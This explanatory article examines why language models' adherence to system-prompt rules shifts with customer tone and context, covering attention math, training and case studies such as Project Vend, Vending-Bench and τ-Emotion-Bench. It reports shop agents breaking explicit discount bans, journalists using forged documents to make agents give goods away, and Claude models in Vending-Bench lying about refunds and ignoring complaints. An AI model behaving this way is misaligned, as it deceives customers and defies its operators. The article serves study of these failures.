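# Why language models can be swayed by customer tone and conversation context despite explicit instructions

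## How a language model receives an instruction

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, and many businesses use them to answer customers. A business usually tells its assistant how to behave with a *system prompt*, which is text it places before the conversation. It may describe the products and lay down rules, and customers typically never see it.

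A rule in the system prompt is only one of the things that shape a language model's reply. The model works from its whole *context*, which is everything it reads before producing its next word: the system prompt, earlier messages, documents and tool results. A customer's message adds both facts and a *tone*, the emotional or social manner of the message, such as anger, politeness, desperation or flattery. Even with the rule still in the system prompt, some models answer differently when only the tone changes or when the conversation has simply grown long, while others change very little.

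Suppose a clothing shop's system prompt contains the line "No refunds after 30 days." A customer who bought a jacket on 1 March writes on 4 April, 34 days later, to say that it does not fit. The customer calls the shop a bunch of crooks and demands a same-day refund.

### The rule and the complaint become one sequence

The model computes with numbers, so software first splits the text into *tokens*, each of which has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, defines tokens as atomic units such as "a word or piece of a word". In the "harmony" format, which OpenAI (2025) documented for its downloadable gpt-oss models, the answer "2 + 2 = 4." becomes the eight tokens 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13, where 17 is the digit 2.

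Special tokens, or *role markers*, show where each message begins and who wrote it. In the harmony format, token 200006 opens a message, the name of a role follows, token 200008 separates this header from the content, and token 200007 closes the message. The model therefore receives the shop's rule as an opening marker, the word "developer", a separator, the text of the rule and a closing marker. The customer's complaint comes next, with "user" in its header. The software then adds an opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

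The role names can be confusing because the shop's system prompt goes into the "developer" message in this format, while the "system" message holds general settings such as the current date. The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024) described the developer role as "formerly 'system'". *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents a range of open models from other families that use quite different token sequences for the same role. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the markers as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse.

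The model receives the developer's rule and the customer's complaint in one sequence of numbers and runs the same computation over both. The application marks each part with a role, so a customer cannot become the developer by typing the word "developer". But the model learns to interpret these markers in training, and their effect on its output depends on that training. Many AI developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the application's developer outranks the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that models differ in whether the system role carries any authority at all.

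### How attention weighs the rule

A token's number is only an index. The model replaces it with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that rewrite them step by step. *Attention* is the operation by which the model weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, write it out for a chatbot. Without their indices for layers and heads, the weight that position $t$ gives to position $j$ is

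$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t^\top k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \exp\left(q_t^\top k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad q_t = W_q h_t, \quad k_j = W_k h_j .$$

Here $t$ is the last position in the sequence so far, from which the model will predict, and $j$ is any position up to and including $t$. The vectors $h_t$ and $h_j$ come from the layer below. $W_q$ and $W_k$ are tables of numbers fixed by training; they turn $h_t$ into a *query* $q_t$ and $h_j$ into a *key* $k_j$. The product $q_t^\top k_j$ is a single number, which is large when the query and key match well. Dividing it by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors are longer. The *softmax* then takes the exponential of each score to make it positive, and divides it by the sum of the exponentials over all positions $i$ from the first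 to $t$, so that the weights add up to 1.

The model then adds up the vectors of all these positions, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\text{Att}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,j}\, W_v h_j ,$$

where $W_v$ is a third trained table, which determines what each position contributes. The result goes into the vector at position $t$.

Suppose the token "30" in the shop's rule scores 2, the word "crooks" in the complaint scores 1, and a comma scores 0. Their weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%. If the customer adds another word that scores 2, the weight of "30" falls to 40%, even though the rule hasn't changed. Because the weights must add up to 1, each added token lowers the weights of the others. This is partly why early instructions are diluted in long conversations.

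Real models do this many times over. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own table, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, so no single number measures the model's attention to the refund rule. An instruction can also be present inside the model and have little effect there. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the internal states of 17 open models with and without various system prompts, and counted the layers whose state changed beyond a set threshold. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts changed half of the layers on average, while safety instructions changed 7%, hardly more than a minimal prompt did. Yet a simple classifier could tell from any layer which category of prompt the model had received. A refund limit does not fit neatly into any of the study's categories, so the percentages do not apply to the shop, but the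 shop's model may well show the same gap between registering an instruction and acting on it.

### From scores to a reply

At the top of the stack the model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which Li and colleagues write as

$$w_{t+1} \sim \text{softmax}(W_e h_t^L).$$

The vector $h_t^L$ is the output of the last layer $L$ at position $t$, and the table $W_e$ holds one row for each token in the vocabulary. The sign $\sim$ means the software draws the next token $w_{t+1}$ at random according to these probabilities. The software then adds the new token to the sequence and runs the whole computation again, so an opening such as "I completely understand" becomes part of the context for everything after it.

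Two settings control how the next token is drawn. *Temperature* divides the logits before the softmax. A lower temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn, and at temperature zero the software always picks it. *Nucleus sampling* keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, and discards the rest. Li and colleagues ran their chatbots at temperature 1.0 with a nucleus sampling total of 0.9.

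Now squeeze the shop's case into a single fork, at which the model either refuses or concedes. (A real reply has many forks, and one that begins with a refusal can still end in an exception.) Call the difference between the two logits the lead $m$ of refusing over conceding, measured in log-odds. At temperature 1.0, with nothing discarded, the chance of conceding is

$$P(\text{concede}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}} .$$

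Suppose that without any rule, refusing has a lead of −1.0 over conceding, so the model concedes 73% of the time. Adding the line "No refunds after 30 days" raises the lead by 3.0, to 2.0, and the model concedes 12% of the time. An angry message then lowers the lead by 1.5, to 0.5, and the model concedes 38% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an instruction shifts probabilities. The rule still prevents most of the refunds that angry customers would otherwise get, but more than a third of these customers get their money anyway.

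The same reduction in the lead can have a large or negligible effect, depending on how big the lead was to begin with. Against a lead of 5.0, a loss of 1.5 raises the rate of conceding from 0.7% to 2.9%, a change that a tester who tries the rule ten times will probably miss. At temperature zero, the model refuses at a lead of 2.0 and also at 0.5, so the customer's anger has no visible effect until it removes the entire lead. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether tone matters even if their models respond to it in much the same way.

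In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested how well a model follows an instruction not to give the obvious answer, with no emotion involved. Rana used 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious single-word answer, such as a question about the capital of France, and told a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not to use that word. Rana first measured the word's probability without the prohibition, then sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the prohibition in place. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when its original probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or above.

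Rana found that among the prompts with the strongest pull, the words "Do not" received the same average attention weight, 0.006, in failures and successes. The two groups differed only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In those layers, the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately, pushed harder towards the forbidden word in failures, and attention pushed against it less. The experiment covers one small model and one-word answers, and a prohibition that names the forbidden word can itself make that word more likely, so its percentages don't predict how often a model handling refunds would fail. The result still weakens the default explanation that the model overlooked the rule.

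Developers who need certainty enforce the limit in software instead of relying on the prompt. In its harmony guide, OpenAI explains how to request a fixed output format in the developer message, but warns that the prompt will "only influence the model's behavior" and that a guarantee requires software that enforces the format during sampling. Similarly, the shop could use a payment system that checks the purchase date and rejects ineligible refunds. The assistant could not then pay out such a refund, though it could still promise one, which would be a separate problem.

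### What training teaches about tone and rules

The 3.0 and the 1.5 come from training. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of mostly human writing. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can hardly predict what people will write, such as a frustrated customer's next message, without representing their emotional states. In human writing, apologies and goodwill gestures often follow furious complaints, so a pretrained model is likely to predict them there. The model also learns what instructions look like and that people often comply with them, but pretraining doesn't teach it to rank a shop's instruction above a customer's.

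*Instruction tuning* trains the model further on pairs of an instruction and a suitable response, so that it answers a request when it might otherwise have continued the text in some other way. The examples include role markers, which the model learns to use to write the assistant's part. It also learns a tone from the examples, such as answering a rude message calmly. But developers cannot write an example for every situation. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the model fills the gaps with what it learned about human behaviour in pretraining, including how people react when someone shouts at them.

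In *preference training*, human or AI raters compare answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Raters tend to like answers that recognize a customer's annoyance, and they can also reward answers that follow the rule. If they also like being agreed with, the training can reinforce sycophancy, which is agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or the task. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges two further limits: training cannot cover every situation that arises in use, and a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then act differently in a new setting. For example, a model that learned to refuse late refunds when customers were polite may still grant them when a customer is furious.

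### Broken instruction, discretion or error

When a model replies differently to an angry customer than it would have to a calm one, it often has not ignored its instructions, though it may seem to have.

Granting the refund on day 34 is a *broken instruction*, meaning an output that violates an explicit instruction that was in force and applied to the case. If the shop had suspended the limit later in the prompt, or if the customer had written on day 29, the same refund would not be a broken instruction.

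The shop's instruction does not cover apologies, exchanges, store credit or handing the case to a human colleague. If the assistant offers the angry customer a voucher and the calm one nothing, that is a *use of discretion*, a change in output that the instruction allows. The shop may dislike it, and the calm customer has reason to. The remedy is a more complete rule. Some cases are borderline, because under OpenAI's Model Spec models should respect the intent of an instruction as well as its letter. For example, a voucher that the customer can cash the next morning is effectively a refund.

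The Model Spec also separates defaults that context can shift from instructions that it cannot. A user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. OpenAI explained in its 2026 account that context can change tone and style in this way, but that truthfulness should change only on explicit instruction. A developer's rule ranks higher still. Under the Model Spec, a moral plea from the user, such as a claim that thousands will die, should not alter how the model reads higher-ranking instructions. By this standard, the customer's fury may change the tone of the refusal but not the decision to refuse. OpenAI announced a reorganised version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with its predecessor and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged,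 with guidelines still open to implicit override. The Model Spec describes a target, and OpenAI states that its models do not fully meet it.

An *accuracy shift* is a change in how often the assistant's answers are correct while it still follows the instruction. Suppose the assistant refuses the refund but says the period ended on 28 March, when it actually ended on 31 March. If it makes this mistake more often with rude customers than with polite ones, tone has affected its accuracy but not its obedience. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) separates the two with a measure called instructional accuracy, which counts an answer as following the instruction if it is of the requested type, even when it is wrong. The labels describe outputs regardless of cause, so an assistant that pays a refund on day 34 because it miscounted the days has still broken the instruction.

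Testing whether tone caused any of this requires repeated trials and a *neutral control*, a comparison prompt of similar length without the emotional or social content under test. With the invented rates of 12% and 38%, one calm message and one angry message would both be refused 55% of the time, so a single trial of each could easily make it look as if anger has no effect.

### When tone should change the answer

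A model that ignored tone would be a bad assistant. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) reported on an update that trained ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress more reliably and to guide people towards real-world support. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, and by OpenAI's figures it cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. In such conversations the model needs to recognise distress to respond well, and often people never say they are distressed.

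A parent who writes to a shop in panic that a child has swallowed a button off the jacket needs an emergency number first, and the panic helps show that this is happening now. A customer who sounds desperate about money may need a gentler answer and perhaps the address of a debt adviser. The refund rule stands in both cases. Facts should be treated separately from tone. "I was in hospital until yesterday" means the same in a calm message as in a furious one, so if the shop makes an exception for illness, the model should apply it to both. The anger of the customer on day 34 suggests that the reply should be short and clear, and that a human colleague might take over, but it is not evidence about the date of purchase, which is all the refund rule depends on.

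## The office shop where customers talked Claude into discounts

In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, did the physical work. The model, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, acted as an *agent*, meaning it used tools and took many steps in a row without a person directing each one. It chose the stock, looked for suppliers on the web, set prices and answered customers on the chat app Slack. Almost all the customers were Anthropic employees.

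### A profit goal and no rule on discounts

Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend* reproduces part of the system prompt. Anthropic told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The other lines cover practical matters, such as addresses, how many products fit in the machine and Andon Labs' hourly charge for labour. None of the printed lines mentions discounts, refunds or free items.

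A goal like this leaves far more cases to judgment than the clothing shop's rule, "No refunds after 30 days". A shopkeeper can cut a price to win a regular customer and still be pursuing profit. Unless the rest of the prompt contained a stricter rule, Claudius was using its discretion each time it gave a discount.

Claudius used that discretion badly. Employees talked it into numerous discount codes, and it let many others use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube (a small, very heavy metal block that became a craze in the office). It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them pointed out that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees", Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Claudius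 had made the plan itself, so dropping it didn't break any instruction from Anthropic.

Some of the losses came from plain mistakes. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them for less than it had paid. For a while it also told customers to send their payments to an account that did not exist.

### Agents that broke an explicit ban

Andon Labs installed similar machines in other offices, and its *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven machines, six models and more than 500 users. The company called all its agents "very sycophantic" and listed "Giving out discounts while being explicitly instructed not to" among their common mistakes. This is the clearest example of a broken instruction in the shop trials. But Andon Labs did not publish the instruction, a conversation in which an agent broke it, or a count of the breaches, so we can't tell how firmly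 the instruction was worded or whether pushy customers caused each breach.

The incidents it did report are more extreme. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. A $1 promotion on crisps might be within the agent's discretion, but selling store credit at a fiftieth of its value cannot serve a profit goal, so that sale broke the instruction to make money.

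After someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance, estimated the cost of the goods at about $493,000 against $40 of revenue, and cancelled orders. Andon Labs found more generally that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped counteract customers' requests. The agents could evidently apply the goal, but often failed to unless someone brought it up.

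### Fewer discounts, more refunds

For the second phase, described in *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and rewrote its instructions. Claudius could now keep records of customers and orders, see what the shop had paid for each item, and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also required it to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among its most effective changes. In this report's terms, the procedure produced a welcome accuracy shift that had nothing to do with tone.

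Anthropic and Andon Labs also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as Claudius's chief executive. It ran on the same underlying model. In one message, it told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions and to sell nothing at a margin below 50%. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many.

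When Claudius asked first and the CEO said yes, neither agent broke the approval rule, but the CEO now decided who got a discount. Andon Labs' founders said in a June 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space that they had strongly prompted the CEO to put profit first, and that it was strict at the start. Then Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and the CEO would make an exception. Because the CEO got these pleas secondhand from Claudius, it may have been responding to the reported hardship more than to anyone's tone.

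It is harder to judge whether the shop followed the margin rule. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, which describes Anthropic's sales charts, says hats with the shop's own branding lost about 50% each. Whether those sales broke the rule depends on when the shop sold the hats, which Anthropic did not report.

It is unclear whether leniency fell overall or only changed form, because Anthropic published how much each type of concession changed but not the counts. Suppose that in some period before the CEO arrived, the shop gave 100 discounts, 20 free items, 10 refunds and 10 credits, or 140 concessions in all. The reported changes would reduce the total to 80. If the same 140 had instead consisted of 40 discounts, 20 free items, 50 refunds and 30 credits, the total would rise to 228.

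Discounts and giveaways shrank while refunds and store credits grew, but these concessions differ in value. A 25% discount costs the shop a quarter of the price, while a full refund costs all of it. A shop also owes a refund when an order never arrives, and Anthropic did not separate such refunds from favours. Nor do the shop's profits show whether Claude became less lenient. The Decoder describes heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits from October, but better prices on ordinary sales could have produced the turnaround even if Claude was just as lenient. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of its CEO.

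### Three weeks in a newsroom

In November 2025 Anthropic lent the shop to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose columnist Joanna Stern wrote about it in an article that To Vima republished. The original version, which used Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules when only a handful of her colleagues were in the chat. After nearly 70 journalists had joined, it cut every price to zero and was soon more than $1,000 in the red. The second version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and had a CEO agent, refused to cut prices at first, but then a reporter produced forged company documents and both agents accepted that everything should be free again.

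Anthropic had told Claudius to generate profits here as well, so setting prices to zero indefinitely violated that instruction. A one-day giveaway, which is how the first collapse began, might still pass as marketing. But much of what swayed the agents was false information about company rules and who was in charge. If the documents had been real, the profit instruction would no longer have applied. An agent that cannot check such claims has a problem with authority and evidence, which a forger could exploit while remaining perfectly polite.

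Stern's account reads as though the journalists wore Claudius down. Anthropic and Andon Labs similarly suggested that the model lost track of its goals and guardrails after its context window filled up. One reporter did exchange more than 140 messages with it. But the number of people could produce the same contrast by itself. If every attempt has a 2% chance of success, ten attempts produce at least one success 18% of the time, and 200 attempts do so 98% of the time, even if the model never becomes easier to persuade. A single customer who talks the price down to zero also makes the item free for everybody else.

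### Newer models in 2026

Later reports are more favourable but include little about discounts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, as saying that after six months the office machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". The founders also told Latent Space that Claudius, by then running on a newer Sonnet model, was better at avoiding prices that were too low. Neither remark comes with figures.

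Lichtenberg also describes a test in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference and tried to trick it. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, whereas the *Journal*'s agents had fallen for forged papers. However, the letter seems to have backed a request for prohibited goods, and even the 2025 Claudius refused orders for sensitive items. Vendo handled its workload less well. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the conference.

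Newer Claude models have made the opposite mistake in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated shop with simulated customers. According to BusinessDay, the models are told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the bank balance after one year, a blunter instruction than the one in the office shop. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer with a faulty product, reasoned that every dollar mattered, and never paid. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also lied about refunds, while Opus 4.8 did not. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that some of the deception returned in the next model, which lied to a supplier about a rival's quote. Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182, partly by ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

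### Was helpfulness training to blame?

In its first report, Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it "far too willing" to grant requests immediately. It repeated this suspicion after phase two, comparing the agents' decisions to those of a friend who wants to be nice. Petersson offered a similar hypothesis to Latent Space. The explanation is plausible because preference training can reward agreeing with people. It also fits well with the fact that some agents gave discounts despite an explicit ban, and that a CEO ordered to pursue profit approved eight of every nine requests.

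One small episode fits this explanation badly. A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Poor business judgement can explain that answer, but an excess of helpfulness cannot, because saying yes would have pleased the customer and made a large profit. The stingy models in the simulation are also hard to explain this way. Anthropic trains them to be helpful assistants too, so that training does not make a model generous under every prompt.

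Vague instructions explain much of the discounting in phase one, when the published prompt gave Claudius no reason to refuse discounts as such. Anthropic later found that better prompts helped curb unwise discounts. But vague instructions cannot explain why the agents ignored an explicit ban.

Missing cost data explains why Claude sold some cubes at a loss, but not why it gave others away, since a free cube loses money whatever it cost.

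Poor memory is a plausible explanation for why Claudius abandoned its plan to end discounts. The shop's full history was too long for the context window, so Claudius depended on notes it wrote for itself, and the plan may not have been in its context when the next customer asked. Poor memory would better explain why Claudius went back to discounts than why it had agreed to them in the first place.

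Claudius also faced far more pressure from its customers than most shopkeepers do. Anthropic's employees tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and Andon Labs usually saw several attempts a day at every site. The pressure also changed over time. Anthropic notes that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals by phase two. If they had asked a fifth as often and Claudius had agreed just as readily, discounts would have fallen by 80% with no improvement in the model.

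Anthropic ran Project Vend as a free-form trial without a control shop. The model, prompt, tools, procedures, management and customers' habits all changed within months, and Anthropic acknowledges that there was no clean break between the phases. Any of these changes, or several together, could have reduced the discounts. The effect of tone is even harder to isolate, because Anthropic never had customers make the same request with and without pleading.

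Separating the explanations would require replaying the same requests to copies of the shop that differ in one respect at a time, such as whether discounts are banned in writing, whether Claude can see what each item costs, or whether it keeps its notes. Each copy would receive every plea alongside a neutral control. If Claude had the ban, the costs and the notes but still gave more to customers who pleaded, then vague instructions, ignorance of costs and forgetting would not be enough to explain it. Attributing the behavior to helpfulness training would also require comparing models that differ only in that training.

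## Service agents tested with angry, anxious and impatient customers

Researchers have built simulated airlines, shops, banks and clinics in which an agent works under a written policy and software plays customers whose manner varies. The software can make nearly the same request calmly and then angrily, which a shop cannot ask of a real customer. Agents often do worse with difficult customers in these tests, but these customers usually differ from easy ones in more than tone.

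### How a simulated service test works

Most of the tests follow τ-Bench, a 2024 benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for customer service agents. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) reuses τ-Bench's airline and retail environments and includes the text of the policies that the agents receive.

The policy serves as the agent's system prompt. In retail, the agent must look up the customer by email, or by name and postcode, before it discusses an order. It can cancel only pending orders, and before making any change it must list the details and get an explicit yes. Its tools read and write a database of 527 users and 1,075 orders. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to switch the payment for an order from a nearly empty gift card to a Mastercard and then change the delivery address. The instructions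 describe the customer as jumpy and in need of quick reassurance. The two models exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation.

Software then compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. An agent fails if it changes the order to the wrong address, even if its messages were kind. But it may still pass if it breaks an instruction by reading out an order before checking who is asking, because reading doesn't change the database. Success rates in these tests therefore measure whether the agent completed the task, and broken instructions need to be counted separately.

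The airline policy states that the booking software does not check the rules on changes and cancellations, so an agent that gives in to a customer can cancel a ticket that it should not. The policy also lets the agent offer a certificate worth $100 per passenger after a cancelled flight, but only to eligible customers who complain and explicitly ask for compensation. An agent that follows the policy can therefore give a certificate to a furious gold member who demands one and nothing to a gold member who stays quiet.

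### One agent, two simulated customers

τ-Emotion-Bench contains 580 tasks in ten domains. Airline, retail, telecom and telehealth have 70 tasks each, and school, basketball, restaurant, travel, cinema and banking have 50 each. Singh and colleagues sort 22 emotions into five families (anger, fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment) and cross them with three levels each of politeness, urgency and trust. That makes 22 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 594 possible customers, from the exasperated, cold and sceptical to the excited, warm and trusting.

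They ran every task three times with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B playing the customer and three times with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. With the Qwen customer, the best agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, averaged 55.9% success and solved 32.2% of tasks on all three tries. With the GLM customer, the best agent, GLM-5.3, averaged 78.6% success and solved 66.5% of tasks on all three tries.

GLM-5.3 had averaged 51.9% with the Qwen customer. Changing the model that played the customer raised this average by 27 points, with the same policies, tools, tasks and emotion instructions. The agent's success rate rose from 32% to 90% in the travel domain but fell from 65% to 57% in the school domain. GLM-5.3 may have done better because the new customer was a closely related model, but DeepSeek's agent also gained 22 points.

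Invented facts cannot account for the gap, since Singh and colleagues confirmed errors by the simulated customer in only 1.1% of failed trials. A likelier cause is a difference in how the two models act out an emotion. Under the prompt, the model playing the customer must express emotion in every message and let it shape "how much you cooperate and share information with the agent". The customer may also walk out if the agent ignores its emotional needs or asks too many redundant questions, and a walkout before the task is finished counts as a failure. When Singh and colleagues generated training conversations with the same prompt and the Qwen customer, 526 of 7,048 ended in a walkout. Frustrated and exasperated customers made up about 20% of these, compared with 12% of the other failures.

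In some trials people played the agent, but nobody played the customer, so the study cannot tell which simulator behaves more like the public.

### Failures that repeat

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *ECom-Bench*, another service test, give the usual formula for consistency:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of tries at a task and $c$ is the number of successes. The fraction is the chance that $k$ tries picked at random from the $n$ were all successful, and the formula averages it over tasks. If the agent solves a task in two of three tries, the fraction is 2/3 for $k = 1$, 1/3 for $k = 2$ and 0 for $k = 3$.

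If every try at every task had the same 55.9% chance of success, an agent would succeed three times in a row on 0.559³, or about 17%, of tasks. At 78.6% the figure would be about 49%. The real figures, 32.2% and 66.5%, are much higher. The three published measures also reveal how many tasks each agent solved once, twice or never:

| Successes in three tries | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, if failures were independent | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, actual | GLM-5.3, if failures were independent | GLM-5.3, actual |
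|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 17.5% | 32.2% | 48.6% | 66.5% |
| Two | 41.3% | 24.2% | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| One | 32.6% | 22.6% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| None | 8.6% | 21.0% | 1.0% | 11.3% |

(DeepSeek's agent faced the Qwen customer, and GLM-5.3 the GLM customer.)

Failures cluster on particular tasks. Differences in difficulty between domains explain little of this clustering. Cubing each domain's success rate separately and averaging the results raises the expected rates only from 17% and 49% to 19% and 52%. Few of the tasks are impossible, since 565 of the 580 were solved by at least one of the 18 models that Singh and colleagues tested.

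Either the tasks or the emotions could explain these clusters. Each task keeps the same emotion on every try, so a customer whose emotion reliably derails the agent would produce the same clusters as a hard task. The emotions were also chosen to fit the tasks. A generator wrote a likely feeling for each customer's situation, and a classifier matched it to one of the 594 combinations. An anxious customer may have a declined payment to sort out, for example, while an excited one is booking a holiday. Differences in success rates between emotions may therefore reflect differences between the tasks.

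Singh and colleagues conclude that emotional customers substantially degrade performance. Their figures show that agents are unreliable when they serve emotional customers, but not how much of the unreliability comes from emotion. A neutral control would show this, and they prepared a version of every task without the emotion instruction for "controlled comparisons", but they report no results for it.

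One result suggests that how well a model handles emotional customers depends in good part on its general competence. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,958 successful conversations with emotional customers, and its average success rate rose from 24.4% to 38.1%. Its results also improved on the original τ-Bench, which does not vary customers' emotions systematically, so the model had evidently learned some things that help with any customer.

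### Ordinary mistakes and broken rules

Singh and colleagues had a language model classify the faults in 6,961 failed conversations. Missing, unnecessary or badly ordered actions made up 25 to 36% of faults, depending on the domain. Misread requests and premature endings made up 20 to 29%, and wrong tool calls 14 to 27%. Ignoring a customer's need for reassurance accounted for less than 2% in every domain. Most of the eight agents in this analysis were small, so the mix may differ for the strongest ones. Without the neutral condition, we can't tell whether emotion made any of these faults more common, so they are not yet evidence of an accuracy shift.

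Policy and interaction faults make up only 4 to 10% of the total, but this category excludes some cases where agents broke instructions. In telecom, 11.9% of faults involved revealing information before the required checks, and these are counted as integrity faults instead.

A separate analysis found that stronger agents generally committed fewer policy violations, but still committed many in airline, telecom and telehealth. For some emotions, their violation rate reached about 67% in telehealth and 91% in telecom. These are peaks, not domain averages, and they may be based on very few tasks because telecom spreads its 70 tasks over 13 emotions, or about five per emotion.

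In every group of models, replies that acknowledged the customer's feelings came with more follow-up questions. These replies were linked to lower success when the customer was enjoying the conversation, and usually when the customer was afraid, but to slightly higher success in several other settings, especially sadness. This does not prove that empathy does harm, because a difficult conversation may call for both sympathy and questions. Extra questions also lower success in this test because they can make the customer leave, as can a purely businesslike answer to someone who needs reassurance. The safest reply is probably a kind sentence followed by the next step.

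### Difficult customers compared with ordinary ones

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared difficult customers with ordinary ones. Its benchmark, τ-Trait, extends τ-Bench with customers who are impatient, sceptical, confused or incoherent, and adds telecom and telehealth tasks.

Simply telling a model to play such a customer worked badly over a long conversation. When people compared the first four customer messages with the last four, they judged that the trait had faded in 94% of cases. (The customers in τ-Emotion-Bench also get their emotions from a prompt, and may cool down in the same way despite the order to show emotion in every message.) He and colleagues instead used an *activation vector*, a direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to a concept. They took four pairs of conversations that differed only in, say, impatience, averaged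 the internal state of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, over each conversation, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(a_i^{\text{impatient}} - a_i^{\text{patient}}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v .$$

*Steering* adds the vector $v$ to the model's internal state $h$ at strength $\alpha$ while the model runs, which makes it write like an impatient customer. With steering, the trait faded in only 23% of conversations and grew stronger in 52%, as a real customer's impatience might.

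The agents' success rates changed by the following percentages compared with ordinary customers:

| Agent | Airline, impatience | Airline, average of four traits | Retail, impatience | Retail, average of four traits | Telecom and telehealth, impatience | Telecom and telehealth, average of four traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | −12.8 | −13.2 | −2.6 | −2.1 | −3.9 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | −4.4 | −5.7 | −25.9 | −28.1 | −16.9 | −12.8 |
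| Kimi K2 | −6.2 | −8.7 | −31.2 | −30.0 | −14.7 | −12.2 |
| GPT-5 | −22.5 | −20.4 | −62.6 | −39.6 | −11.5 | −19.9 |

He and colleagues summarise the loss as 4 to 20% on average, but it varied widely. GPT-5, the newest of the four agents, lost the most on average in every domain, while GLM-4.5 lost very little with difficult customers in retail. Impatience did not always cause the largest loss. In retail, confusion, which is hardly a matter of tone, hurt GPT-4o and Kimi K2 more.

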